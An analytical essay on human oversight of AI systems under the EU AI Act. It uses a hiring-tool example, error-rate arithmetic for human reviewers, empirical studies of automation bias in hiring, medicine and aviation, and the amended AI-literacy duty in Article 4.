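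In recital 5, the European Union justified the change as a way to avoid duplication. That is reasonable for risk management, since makers of medical devices already work in much the same order under ISO 14971. Human oversight may be harder to replace. The Commission can limit the oversight requirements in Article 14, but an equivalent rule would have to protect people just as well against over-reliance on AI output. Anyone assessing human oversight of a medical system after 2027 should look at the Commission's decision as well as the Act.

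None of this affects the hiring tool, which is not part of a regulated product.

### Duties placed directly on systems and models

The amendment of July 2026 also added a ban that depends largely on a system's technical safeguards. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has prohibited certain AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider may not sell a system intended to produce such material. It also may not sell a general image generator if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it.

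In recital 12, the European Union gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. It considers them adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or others report. Some of the listed safeguards, such as handling reports from the public, still need people, but a provider cannot meet this standard just by telling customers not to misuse the system.

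An organisation that uses the system breaks the ban only if it does so for the prohibited purpose. A company that makes ordinary advertisements with a poorly protected image generator is not in breach, although the generator's provider may be.

The same law relaxed the literacy duty in Article 4, so it required less of organisations that train staff and more of companies that build certain systems. The recitals justify the literacy change by the burden on smaller companies, and the ban by the spread of "nudification" apps and the severe harm they cause. The two changes therefore probably do not reflect a general judgement that technical safeguards work better than people. The ban also concerns deliberate abuse more than AI error. Still, it shows that EU law can require a provider to demonstrate that its safeguards work, which goes further than the "appropriate" standard in Article 15.

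Separate rules have applied to general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, since August 2025. The strictest rules cover models with systemic risk, meaning possible large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke unwanted behavior, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

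A voluntary code of practice describes how providers of general-purpose AI models can comply. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers that follow the code must assign responsibility within the company for risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and must give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models, so following the code does not create a presumption of compliance.

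These duties address dangers to society as a whole, so they do little for a welder rejected by a hiring tool. A model could pass every evaluation for those dangers and still misread one kind of certificate. The company that builds the hiring tool on the model remains responsible for the tool's accuracy.

A company that builds a high-risk system on another provider's model may not have the information it needs. As Punzi and colleagues point out, the model's provider must give authorities detailed documentation but owes companies that build on the model much less, and it can invoke trade secrets. Article 25 provides for written agreements to fill such gaps, but a small software company may have little bargaining power. An update may also change the model, so that earlier accuracy figures no longer hold.

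### The order applied to the hiring tool

Before relying on the reviewer, the software company should find out where the tool's errors come from. In the illustrative case, 40 of the 100 monthly errors involve foreign certificates. The company could add examples of these certificates to the training data, use a better document reader or match the certificates against a list of recognised equivalents. If this prevents 30 of the 40 errors, the reviewer has 70 errors a month to find instead of 100.

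The company should also test which parts of an application most affect the result. Punzi and colleagues suggest removing individual items from a CV to see whether the score changes, and running invented applicants with different backgrounds through the tool. Their full checklist for hiring tools is long, with 94 items and 488 questions. They developed it with a bank's software and compliance teams, but have not yet measured whether using it improves the tools.

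If no fix works, the company can narrow the tool's purpose or have it give no recommendation when it can't read a certificate. In the example, the reviewer would then judge 80 applications without advice, including the 40 the tool used to get right. That is more work, but the prescribing experiment described earlier gives some reason to prefer no advice to wrong advice. The tool's accuracy on the other 920 would be about 93 per cent even though it was no better at reading certificates, so the company should declare, alongside that figure, how often the tool gives no recommendation.

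The company can reasonably rely on the reviewer only after this, for the cases that remain, such as CVs so vague that experienced recruiters would disagree about them. It should still add controls that do not depend on one person's attention, such as an alert when the rejection rate for a group of applicants suddenly rises. In its instructions, the company should explain to the employer which errors remain common, which applicants they affect, and what the reviewer needs to look at to find them.

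An employer buying a system can ask for the records behind these steps. The useful ones are the test results before and after each fix, the figures for different groups, and the reasons for rejecting other fixes as unfeasible. If the company has only an overall accuracy figure and a statement that a human makes the final decision, the employer has no good evidence that the company tried to reduce errors through design before relying on human review, and doesn't know which mistakes its reviewer is supposed to catch.

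## Estimating how many errors a reviewer will catch

The provider's design work determines how many errors reach the reviewer. The employer has to estimate how many of those errors the reviewer will correct and how many new ones the reviewer will make, since anyone who overrules a system will sometimes overrule it when it is right.

### The arithmetic of a yes-or-no review

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the false override rate. A wrong recommendation survives the review with probability 1 − *d*, and a correct one turns into a wrong decision with probability *f*. For yes-or-no decisions, the share of final decisions that are wrong is therefore:

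*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The hiring tool has an error rate of 10 per cent, so 100 of its 1,000 recommendations each month are wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer reads all 1,000 files, catches 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly changes 5 per cent of the correct recommendations. The reviewer corrects 40 of the wrong recommendations and misses 60, but also changes 45 of the 900 correct ones. These 85 changes leave 105 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if the employer had followed the tool without any review.

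The reviewer does worse than nothing here even though the catch rate is eight times the false override rate. The reason is that there are nine times as many correct recommendations to spoil as wrong ones to fix. Review reduces the number of errors only if the formula above gives less than *e*, which simplifies to:

*d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

At an error rate of 10 per cent, the right-hand side is 9 and this reviewer's ratio is 8. The table shows the same reviewer checking systems with lower and higher error rates.

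| System's error rate | Wrong decisions per 1,000 without review | Wrong decisions per 1,000 with this reviewer | Ratio *d*/*f* that review must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 160 | 4 |
| 10% | 100 | 105 | 9 |
| 5% | 50 | about 78 | 19 |
| 2% | 20 | 61 | 49 |
| 1% | 10 | about 56 | 99 |

A more accurate system needs a more precise reviewer. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of the errors does net harm if they also overturn more than about 4 in every 1,000 correct recommendations. The software company's partial fix for the trouble with foreign certificates, described earlier, has the same effect on a smaller scale. It cuts the errors from 100 to 70, but with the same reviewer the employer would end up with about 89 wrong decisions, which is fewer than the 105 before the fix but more than the 70 it would get with no review.

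One solution is to review fewer files. Before that fix, the tool was wrong about 40 of the 80 applicants with foreign certificates, so among those files the ratio only has to exceed 1. If the reviewer read only those 80, with the same two rates, they would correct 16 errors and create 2. The month would end with 86 wrong decisions, and the reviewer would have done less than a tenth of the reading.

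Telling the reviewer to be more critical is less promising. A reviewer can raise the catch rate by objecting more often, but that usually raises the false override rate too. If *d* rose to 60 per cent and *f* to 8 per cent, the employer would have 112 wrong decisions. A better ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones would help, but a general instruction to be suspicious does not provide it.

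The AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, so an employer can't drop the reviewer, whatever the estimate shows. But the estimate does show whether the employer can count that oversight as protection against AI error.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives every error the same weight, but a rejected welder would probably consider losing the job worse than a wasted interview. Suppose 80 of the tool's 100 errors are wrongful rejections, and the reviewer rereads only the rejections. Each of the 40 corrections then rescues a qualified applicant, and each of the 45 false overrides invites an unqualified one. Wrongful rejections fall from 80 to 40, and wrongful invitations rise from 20 to 65. The total is still 105, but the review does more good than harm if a wrongful rejection is even 15 per cent worse than a wrongful invitation. (This assumes the employer can hold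 the extra interviews. If the number of places is fixed, an unqualified invitee may push out a qualified one.) It is therefore worth estimating both rates separately for rejections and invitations.

The table also assumes that a reviewer performs equally well whatever the error rate, which is doubtful. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. If reviewers of AI output behave similarly, the catch rate will fall as errors become rarer, while the required ratio rises. Reviewers who rarely expect an error may also override less often, so *f* could fall too, and it isn't obvious whether *f* or the catch rate would fall faster.

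A harder problem is deciding what counts as an error. In an experiment, the researchers know the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that oversight under Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and they ask whether the employer's overseer would be bound by the provider's idea of fairness in hiring. Views of the correct outcome can also change over time. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is, for now, the only viable way to prove that automation bias occurred. An employer can still measure a catch rate, but only against agreed answers, and there may be little agreement about borderline applicants.

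### Where the attention goes

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran some of the first experiments on automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who faced the same events without an aid. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions, even when other instruments that they knew to be fully reliable contradicted the aid.

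Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) attributes such results to how people divide their attention. An operator with several tasks pays less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling well. That is sensible most of the time, but every check that turns up nothing makes the next one seem less necessary. Sometimes people look at information that contradicts the machine's output and fail to take it in. On this account, reviewers who are neither lazy nor credulous can still miss errors simply because the tool is usually right and they have other work to do, as is the case in most personnel departments.

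### Hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment on decisions like the hiring tool's. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe its three stages in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

They first recruited 528 members of the public in the two countries to act as applicants. For the hiring scenario, the applicants did as many additions as they could in five minutes. For the lending scenario, they received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict these results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, along with age, education, income and an interview score, and they favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

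In the last stage, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had advice from a fair AI and 477 had it from a generic one. The AI graded each applicant overall and on individual characteristics. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose did well.

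The professionals deferred to neither the fair AI nor the discriminatory one. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A news summary, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), leads with the finding that they were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and a reader could easily take it to mean that they deferred to both.

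The advice still changed who got chosen. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the longer report on the experiment, shows that people who had no AI favoured women by 4.2 percentage points, so a woman paired with an otherwise identical man was chosen about 54 per cent of the time. They were also 3.5 points less likely to choose an applicant from the other country. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also moved choices against Italians, even among the Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias without it. The fair AI did not remove the German professionals' bias against Italians.

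Weak compliance with a biased system's advice therefore does not prevent discrimination. Even if each reviewer rejects nearly half of the advice, its small push in the same direction adds up over thousands of decisions.

Rejecting the advice also led to worse results. With either AI, the people hiring professionals chose completed 59.9 additions on average, hardly more than the 59.1 without AI. If the professionals had always followed the advice, the average would have been 64.8 with the generic AI and 61.2 with the fair one. Bankers who used the generic AI got back 109.8 points on a loan of 100, and would have got 119.8 by following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, rather than automation bias. Participants partly overrode the fair AI to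 favour the kind of applicant they preferred themselves, so the discrimination in those cases came from the human check.

The 55 per cent may not apply to a real personnel department. Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance, which is unsurprising because they had to guess a stranger's speed at sums from age, income and a few other details. A recruiter with a full application has more information. The models were also trained on the same pool of applicants they graded, so their advantage over the professionals is probably overstated.

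An experiment at the University of Washington had a very different result. In it, 528 people chose between job candidates with advice from an AI that favoured candidates of a particular race. According to *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, people with this advice selected the favoured candidates up to 90 per cent of the time, while people without AI selected from all groups at equal rates. The 90 per cent is the highest figure, not the average. The equal rates without AI also suggest that the applications gave little reason to prefer one group, and advice may carry more weight when nothing else separates the candidates. Even so, the gap between 55 and 90 per cent is too large to give a typical rate at which people follow hiring advice.

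### Clinicians reading knee scans

A medical study was much more encouraging. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals read 200 knee MRI scans to judge whether a ligament had ruptured. They read the scans twice, 14 days apart, once with an AI diagnosis and once without, in random order. The researchers took the correct answer from surgery or, if the patient had not had surgery, from a panel of three senior specialists.

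The clinicians' average accuracy was 87.2 per cent without the AI and 96.4 per cent with it. The AI alone was correct about 90.9 per cent of the time, so the clinicians and the AI together did better than either alone.

The published results are detailed enough to calculate both of the reviewer's rates. The AI gave the wrong diagnosis in about 9 per cent of the 8,000 readings, close to the hiring tool's 10 per cent. The clinician still reached the right answer in about 67 per cent of those cases, which is the catch rate. When the AI was right, the clinician ended up wrong in about 0.7 per cent of cases. The catch rate is about 100 times that figure, and at this error rate it only had to be more than 10 times as high for review to correct more errors than it introduced.

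Even here, wrong advice made clinicians less accurate. On scans the AI got wrong, they were right 77 per cent of the time without it and 67 per cent with it. In 132 readings, a clinician who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong diagnosis from the AI. These cases made up 45.5 per cent of all mistakes in the round with AI, though a few may have occurred because people do not always read the same scan the same way twice.

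The researchers had shown the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses beforehand and warned them not to rely on the AI when it reported low confidence. The clinicians still made more mistakes in the low-confidence range, and over part of it they did worse than without the AI. The researchers later interviewed 20 of them, and all denied that the AI had misled them. Similarly, how much the Joint Research Centre's participants said they relied on the AI was unrelated to how often they followed it, so asking reviewers is evidently a poor way to estimate how many errors they will catch.

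One possible remedy is to hide the advice when it is likely to mislead. In a simulation with the knee data, withholding the diagnosis for the 16 riskiest scans removed 41.7 per cent of the misleading cases and only 3.2 per cent of the helpful corrections, reducing total mistakes by 8.6 per cent. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) has since studied the same idea as a way to stop clinicians relying on predictions that are less accurate for some groups of patients.

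Several conditions favoured these clinicians. They had the scan, so they could check the AI against the evidence it had used. Each scan had a definite answer. They had nothing else to do, and they knew they were being tested. A reviewer who sees a score and a CV summary at the end of a day of other work has none of these advantages.

Other results are less favourable, even when people know the system can fail. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) warned some participants in a classification task about AI error. The warning offered some protection, but people with AI support still made more errors than people who worked without it. There was no significant difference in how readily people followed the AI's false positives and its false negatives, which is a little reassuring for an employer that has measured only one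 kind of error.

### How far expertise protects

The knee experiment compared three groups with different experience. The last column shows how many scans out of 200 an average member of each group got right at first but wrong after seeing a wrong diagnosis.

| Group | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Scans per person on which the AI misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior specialists (9) | 96.5% | 98.2% | 1.6 |
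| Specialists in training (16) | 89.8% | 96.2% | 3.1 |
| Other orthopaedic clinicians (15) | 79.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 |

Expertise made clinicians less likely to be misled, but did not remove the risk. The AI misled the senior specialists about a third as often as the clinicians from outside the specialty. The senior specialists made few mistakes with AI, but misleading advice accounted for 42 per cent of those they did make, about the same share as for the trainees (41 per cent) and somewhat less than for the clinicians from outside the specialty (51 per cent).

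The group that was easiest to mislead also gained the most from the AI, which corrected far more of the group's mistakes than it caused. With AI, clinicians without specialist training came within about a percentage point of senior specialists working alone. An organisation that wants the best average result might therefore accept less experienced reviewers, but one that relies on reviewers to catch the system's errors should not, because experience made the difference in those cases.

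Parasuraman and Manzey reached a more pessimistic view from older research, mostly on aviation and process control. They found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove complacency. The two results are compatible if expertise is partly knowledge of the subject and partly a habit of checking. Knowledge lets a senior specialist see at a glance that a ligament is intact and compare that judgment with the machine's, but it does not help a senior pilot who has stopped looking at a gauge.

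Job experience is a weaker sign than either of these. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 44 per cent of the professionals had more than five years in their field and 55 per cent often used decision-support software, yet as a group they could not predict who would do well. An employer should ask whether its reviewer can judge the particular thing the tool gets wrong, such as what a Turkish welding certificate covers, because years in recruitment do not establish that.

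### Whether the person or the system is better alone

The most general evidence comes from two meta-analyses. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, performed better alone.

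The second figure does not show that adding a person makes an AI system worse on average, since in some experiments the person outperformed the AI. The results are more useful when divided by which did better alone. When people did, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI did, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the hiring tool's reviewer does.

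Two tasks from one experiment show both patterns. The tasks used the same interface and the same kind of participants, and the AI was 73 per cent accurate in each.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Human involvement cut errors from 27 to 10 per 100 on the bird task, and raised them from 27 to 31 on the hotel review task. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

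Their data predate most work on current language models. A follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI and used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few researchers test the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some individual numbers may be wrong, and the studies differ so much that the averages predict little about any one workplace. The analysis also lags behind the newest models because it includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear.

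In these newer studies, the AI clearly outperformed people working alone on tasks that involved choosing between options. If that continues, more reviewers will, like the people who judged hotel reviews, overrule a system that is better at the task than they are. An employer might conclude that reviewing a strong system's output is pointless.

The knee experiment is a good reason not to go that far. The AI was more accurate than the average clinician, and much more accurate than the clinicians from outside the specialty, but each of the three groups did better with the AI than the AI did alone, because the clinicians and the AI tended to fail on different scans. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system overall can still be valuable if they are good at the cases it gets wrong and leave the rest alone. Conversely, a very good recruiter adds little if the same badly written CV misleads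 both them and the tool.

### A range for the hiring tool

These experiments suggest a very wide range of possible results for the employer. If its reviewer performed like the clinicians, with a catch rate of 67 per cent and a false override rate of 0.7 per cent, the 100 errors a month would fall to about 39. If the reviewer instead overruled the tool 45 per cent of the time whether it was right or wrong, much as the professionals in Italy and Germany did with even the clearest advice, 55 errors would remain and the reviewer would add 405 new ones. The total would be 460 wrong decisions, even though this reviewer would have a higher catch rate than the one in the section's first example.

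The second case is extreme, and an employer would surely notice 450 overrides a month. But it shows why a catch rate is almost worthless when a provider or research paper quotes it alone. A catch rate is useful only with the false override rate and the system's error rate, for a task in which the reviewer had similar evidence and time.

Until it has its own measurements, the employer can at least test the reviewer without the tool on the kinds of application the tool tends to get wrong. The result will probably overstate how many errors the reviewer will catch when using the tool. The students in the flight task scored 97 per cent without an aid and 59 per cent with one that failed them, and the clinicians fell from 77 to 67 per cent. So if the reviewer working alone recognises only half of the qualified welders with foreign certificates, the employer should plan for a catch rate below 50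 per cent on those files. It can then use the formula to work out how many false overrides it can allow. At a catch rate of 40 per cent across all files, the limit is 40 of the 900 correct recommendations a month, or about two each working day.

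## Training staff under the literacy duty

Employers usually respond to a reviewer who misses too many errors with training. Neither the old nor the new version of the literacy duty in Article 4 sets a target for how many errors anyone should catch, so an employer has to consider separately what the law requires of a training programme and what it can do about AI error.

### The old and new wording

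The mark-up by Osborne Clarke shows both versions of Article 4.

| Element | Until 26 July 2026 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers and deployers | Providers and deployers |
| What they must do | "take measures to ensure" literacy | "take measures to support the development of" literacy |
| Level to aim for | "a sufficient level" | None stated |
| Effort | "to their best extent" | None stated |
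| Individual employees | Not mentioned | No need to guarantee any specific level |
| What to take into account | Staff's knowledge, experience, education and training, the context of use, and the people affected | The same |
| Public bodies | Not mentioned | The Commission and member states must support companies, and the EU's AI Board must adopt recommendations |

The old duty only required employers to do their best to train everyone. An employer that did so was not in breach even if one clerk learned nothing, so the new sentence about individuals mostly confirms the old rule.

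Removing the word "sufficient" probably matters more. Under the old text, an authority could ask what a reviewer needed to know for the job and whether the employer had done all it could to teach them. An employer that could afford a two-day course but showed a 20-minute video could be faulted on both points. Now the employer only has to take measures that help its staff learn.

The employer still has to take some measures, and they have to suit the staff, the context and the people affected. Giving its reviewer only a general course on writing chatbot prompts would be hard to defend under either version of the duty, because the course would ignore both the hiring tool and the applicants. It is unclear how much less than a proper course would be enough, since authorities only began enforcing the duty in August 2026.

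There was also a dispute about which systems the duty covers. In a post on the blog EU Law Analysis, Cabral (2025) argued that it does not reach systems outside the Act's main categories. Article 3(56) defines literacy with reference to people's rights and obligations under the Act. According to Cabral, the Act creates none for those other systems, so neither the definition nor Article 4 can apply to them. The amendment did not change the definition, so a company could still try this argument for a simple translation tool. The argument seems weak, because Article 4 refers to AI systems without qualification and is itself an obligation. The Commission considers that even a company whose staff use ChatGPT to write advertisements must inform them of specific risks, such as invented facts. The dispute does not affect the hiring tool, which is high-risk.

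### How the duty came to change

The Commission's original proposal, which Digital Policy Alert dates to 19 November 2025, went further than the final text. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* describes a plan to replace the mandatory literacy duty with a requirement that the Commission and the member states encourage companies to act.

The EU's data protection authorities advised against this in a joint opinion in January 2026. They wanted any new task for governments to supplement the companies' duty, not replace it.

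Member states had mixed views. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a March working paper, contains a draft that kept the Commission's approach. According to the draft's recital, a general duty was ineffective because one solution did not suit all companies, and more specific training duties, such as the one for overseers in Article 26(2), would remain. Estonia objected to moving the duty to governments, arguing that AI literacy was necessary for competitiveness and relevant to every role, and that governments should help companies, especially smaller ones, meet the duty. Ireland asked for guidance on what the change would mean for national authorities.

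Parliament also wanted to keep a duty on companies. It adopted its amendments by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The final text followed a political agreement on 7 May 2026 and is close to what Estonia and Parliament had asked for.

The European Union explained in recital 8 of the amending regulation why it had still relaxed the duty. It said that stakeholders' experience had shown that "stringent obligations" did not suit every kind of company, and that data indicated an additional burden, particularly for smaller ones. It identified neither the stakeholders nor the data. The word "stringent" is a little surprising, because the Commission had told companies in 2025 that its AI Office would not impose strict requirements under Article 4. The final recital omits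 the Council draft's claim that a general duty was ineffective.

In *EU AI Act* (2026), AI Campus welcomed the outcome as a pragmatic recalibration. It is a German platform that offers free AI courses, so it had some interest in keeping the duty.

The arguments in recital 8, the Council draft and Estonia's comments concern cost, suitability and competitiveness. None relies on evidence about whether trained staff catch more AI errors. The lawmakers therefore gave no estimate of how much protection the old duty provided or how much the change might remove.

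### What a programme must contain

The amended article requires the Commission to publish practical examples of compliance. It also requires the European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the member states are represented, to adopt recommendations that include common objectives. Neither the examples nor the recommendations seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

The most useful official guidance is still the Commission's *AI Literacy - Questions & Answers* from 2025, which Spain's supervisory authority, AESIA, also publishes. It explains the old duty, so a programme that follows it should easily satisfy the new one.

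The Commission expects an organisation to start with a general understanding of what AI is, how it works, which systems the organisation uses, and what their opportunities and dangers are. It should then consider whether it is a provider or a deployer, and what its staff need to know about the risks of their particular systems. It should base its training on the answers and allow for differences in what people already know.

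Several of the Commission's other answers are helpful for planning:

- Asking staff to read the instructions for use may well be insufficient.
- A person who checks an AI system's output needs skills that fit that system.
- People with a degree in AI development normally count as literate, but they may still need to learn about legal and ethical issues.
- An organisation can keep its own record of training and other guidance. It needs no certificate and no AI officer.
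- It has no obligation to measure what employees know.

The last answer makes compliance easy, but an attendance list does not show whether the reviewer learned to recognise a wrong recommendation. The Dutch data protection authority goes further in its October 2025 guidance. The website SAIG lists four steps from that guidance, the last of which is evaluation.

Companies looking for examples can use the European Commission's repository, which contains more than 40 literacy programmes from companies and public bodies. According to the Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*, copying one of these programmes does not create a presumption of compliance. The Commission checks the entries for transparency and reliability but does not evaluate or endorse them, so inclusion is not evidence that a programme works.

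Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, found no published evidence that any literacy programme does what Article 4 requires. They suggest several reasons. Employers mostly train people to be productive with AI, while the law is concerned with how systems fail and cause harm. Course sellers have an incentive to make their courses look compliant without testing whether anyone learned anything. The validated tests of AI literacy are mostly for students and the general public. They advise against a certificate for now because it would only make untested courses look rigorous.

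### A programme for the hiring tool's staff

Velasco and colleagues propose three levels of training, which depend on how a person works with AI and not on seniority or technical background. Each level includes the ones before it. Applied to the hiring tool, they might look like this:

| Who | What they learn | What the employer records |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the personnel department, and any outside recruiters | What AI is, which systems the employer uses, and general risks such as bias, invented facts and leaks of personal data | Who took part and when |
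| Clerks who load applications, and managers who receive the shortlist | What a "yes" or "no" from the tool means, which documents it reads badly, how to check a doubtful result, and whom to tell | Training on this tool, with a short note on why each role needs it |
| The reviewer | Where the tool's errors occur, how to recognise them, when to override a recommendation and when to leave it alone | A test of competence, repeated every year and whenever the tool changes |

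The third row covers more than Article 4 requires. It is included because a separate duty to assign competent overseers will apply to the hiring tool from December 2027.

The second row is easy to neglect. In the illustrative example, the tool is wrong about 40 of the 80 applicants with foreign certificates. A clerk who knows this can scan those certificates more carefully or enter the qualification by hand, which may prevent some errors before the review. A manager who knows it is less likely to assume from a short list of candidates that nobody else was qualified.

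To train its reviewer, the employer also needs the software company to say which applicants the tool misjudges. Otherwise, the employer can teach the reviewer only that AI makes mistakes.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

Some of the best evidence on people with AI training comes from medicine. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan for the trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically, which is probably much more than most employers would offer under Article 4.

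Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the model's recommendations unchanged, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, graded the reasoning.

The physicians with sound advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, compared with 73.3 per cent for those with partly wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Those with sound advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for the other group.

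These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the second group had no planted error. If the two groups did equally well on those unaltered cases, the second group got the top diagnosis right in only about 62 per cent of the altered ones, or about 54 per cent using the adjusted difference. Consultation was also voluntary, and only about 70 per cent of the physicians in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. By contrast, the hiring tool's reviewer sees every recommendation.

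The trial shows that physicians were still quite vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. It cannot show whether the training helped, because there was no untrained group for comparison. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's registration, states that every participant took the course beforehand. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points, or 14.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have objected to calling this result automation bias, and the design does allow other explanations. The comparison group received good advice rather than no advice. If a physician working alone would have missed a diagnosis, good advice would have corrected the mistake and wrong advice would have left it in place. That case adds to the difference between the groups even though the wrong advice didn't cause the mistake. No group received the same wrong advice from a human colleague, so we also don't know whether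 it mattered that the advice came from a machine.

This distinction matters to the employer because the remedies differ. A reviewer who trusts the tool too much needs to check its output more. More scepticism won't help a reviewer who cannot tell whether a Turkish certificate covers pipe welding, and who needs to learn about certificates instead.

### What a trained physician gains from AI

The same group ran an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, with 60 physicians who had also had AI training. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4 per cent, compared with 42.6 per cent for those with only conventional resources, and took about the same time per case. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so even trained users did not get the full benefit of its advice.

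An American trial of 50 physicians, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), had a much less impressive result. According to a later review, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians scored 76 per cent with a language model and 74 per cent without, which is not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

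Both groups in the Pakistani trial had taken the course, so its gain of about 28 points measures the effect of access to the model, not of the training. Comparing it with the American trial's gain of 2 points does not isolate the effect of training either. The trials differed in country and date, and the physicians in Pakistan scored far lower without the model than those in the United States, so they had much more room to improve. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a more recent simulation study, does mention the possibility that AI support helps more when it comes with literacy training.

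If the training helped at all, it helped people use advice that was mostly good. That skill is valuable for a hospital, but it differs from rejecting bad advice. A course that makes people more comfortable with a tool could conceivably make them better at using good advice but worse at rejecting bad advice.

### Training in which the system fails

Fewer experiments compare different kinds of training. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some were only told that the aid could be wrong, while others saw it fail during their training. The researchers then recorded how much of the relevant information each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis.

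People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more, but still not everything they needed to. When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. With only 24 participants, the experiment is better evidence that the training changed how people checked than that it prevented wrong decisions.

The effect of training also depends on the kind of error. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) describes another flight simulation, in which training about automation bias reduced commission errors (following wrong advice) but not omission errors (missing what the system failed to announce). This makes sense if omission errors are mostly lapses of attention, since a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to suspect. The hiring tool's reviewer might learn to question a doubtful "no" and still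 overlook an expired licence that the tool did not flag.

Chiang and Yin (2022) tested machine-learning tutorials on laypeople and included an untrained group for comparison. An interactive tutorial about the specific model helped people who were good at the task rely less on the model when they could do better themselves. People who were bad at the task relied on the model just as much with a tutorial as without. This fits the knee-scan results described earlier, in which senior specialists were the hardest to mislead. Literacy training may be most useful to people who already know the subject, so it may be a poor substitute for subject knowledge.

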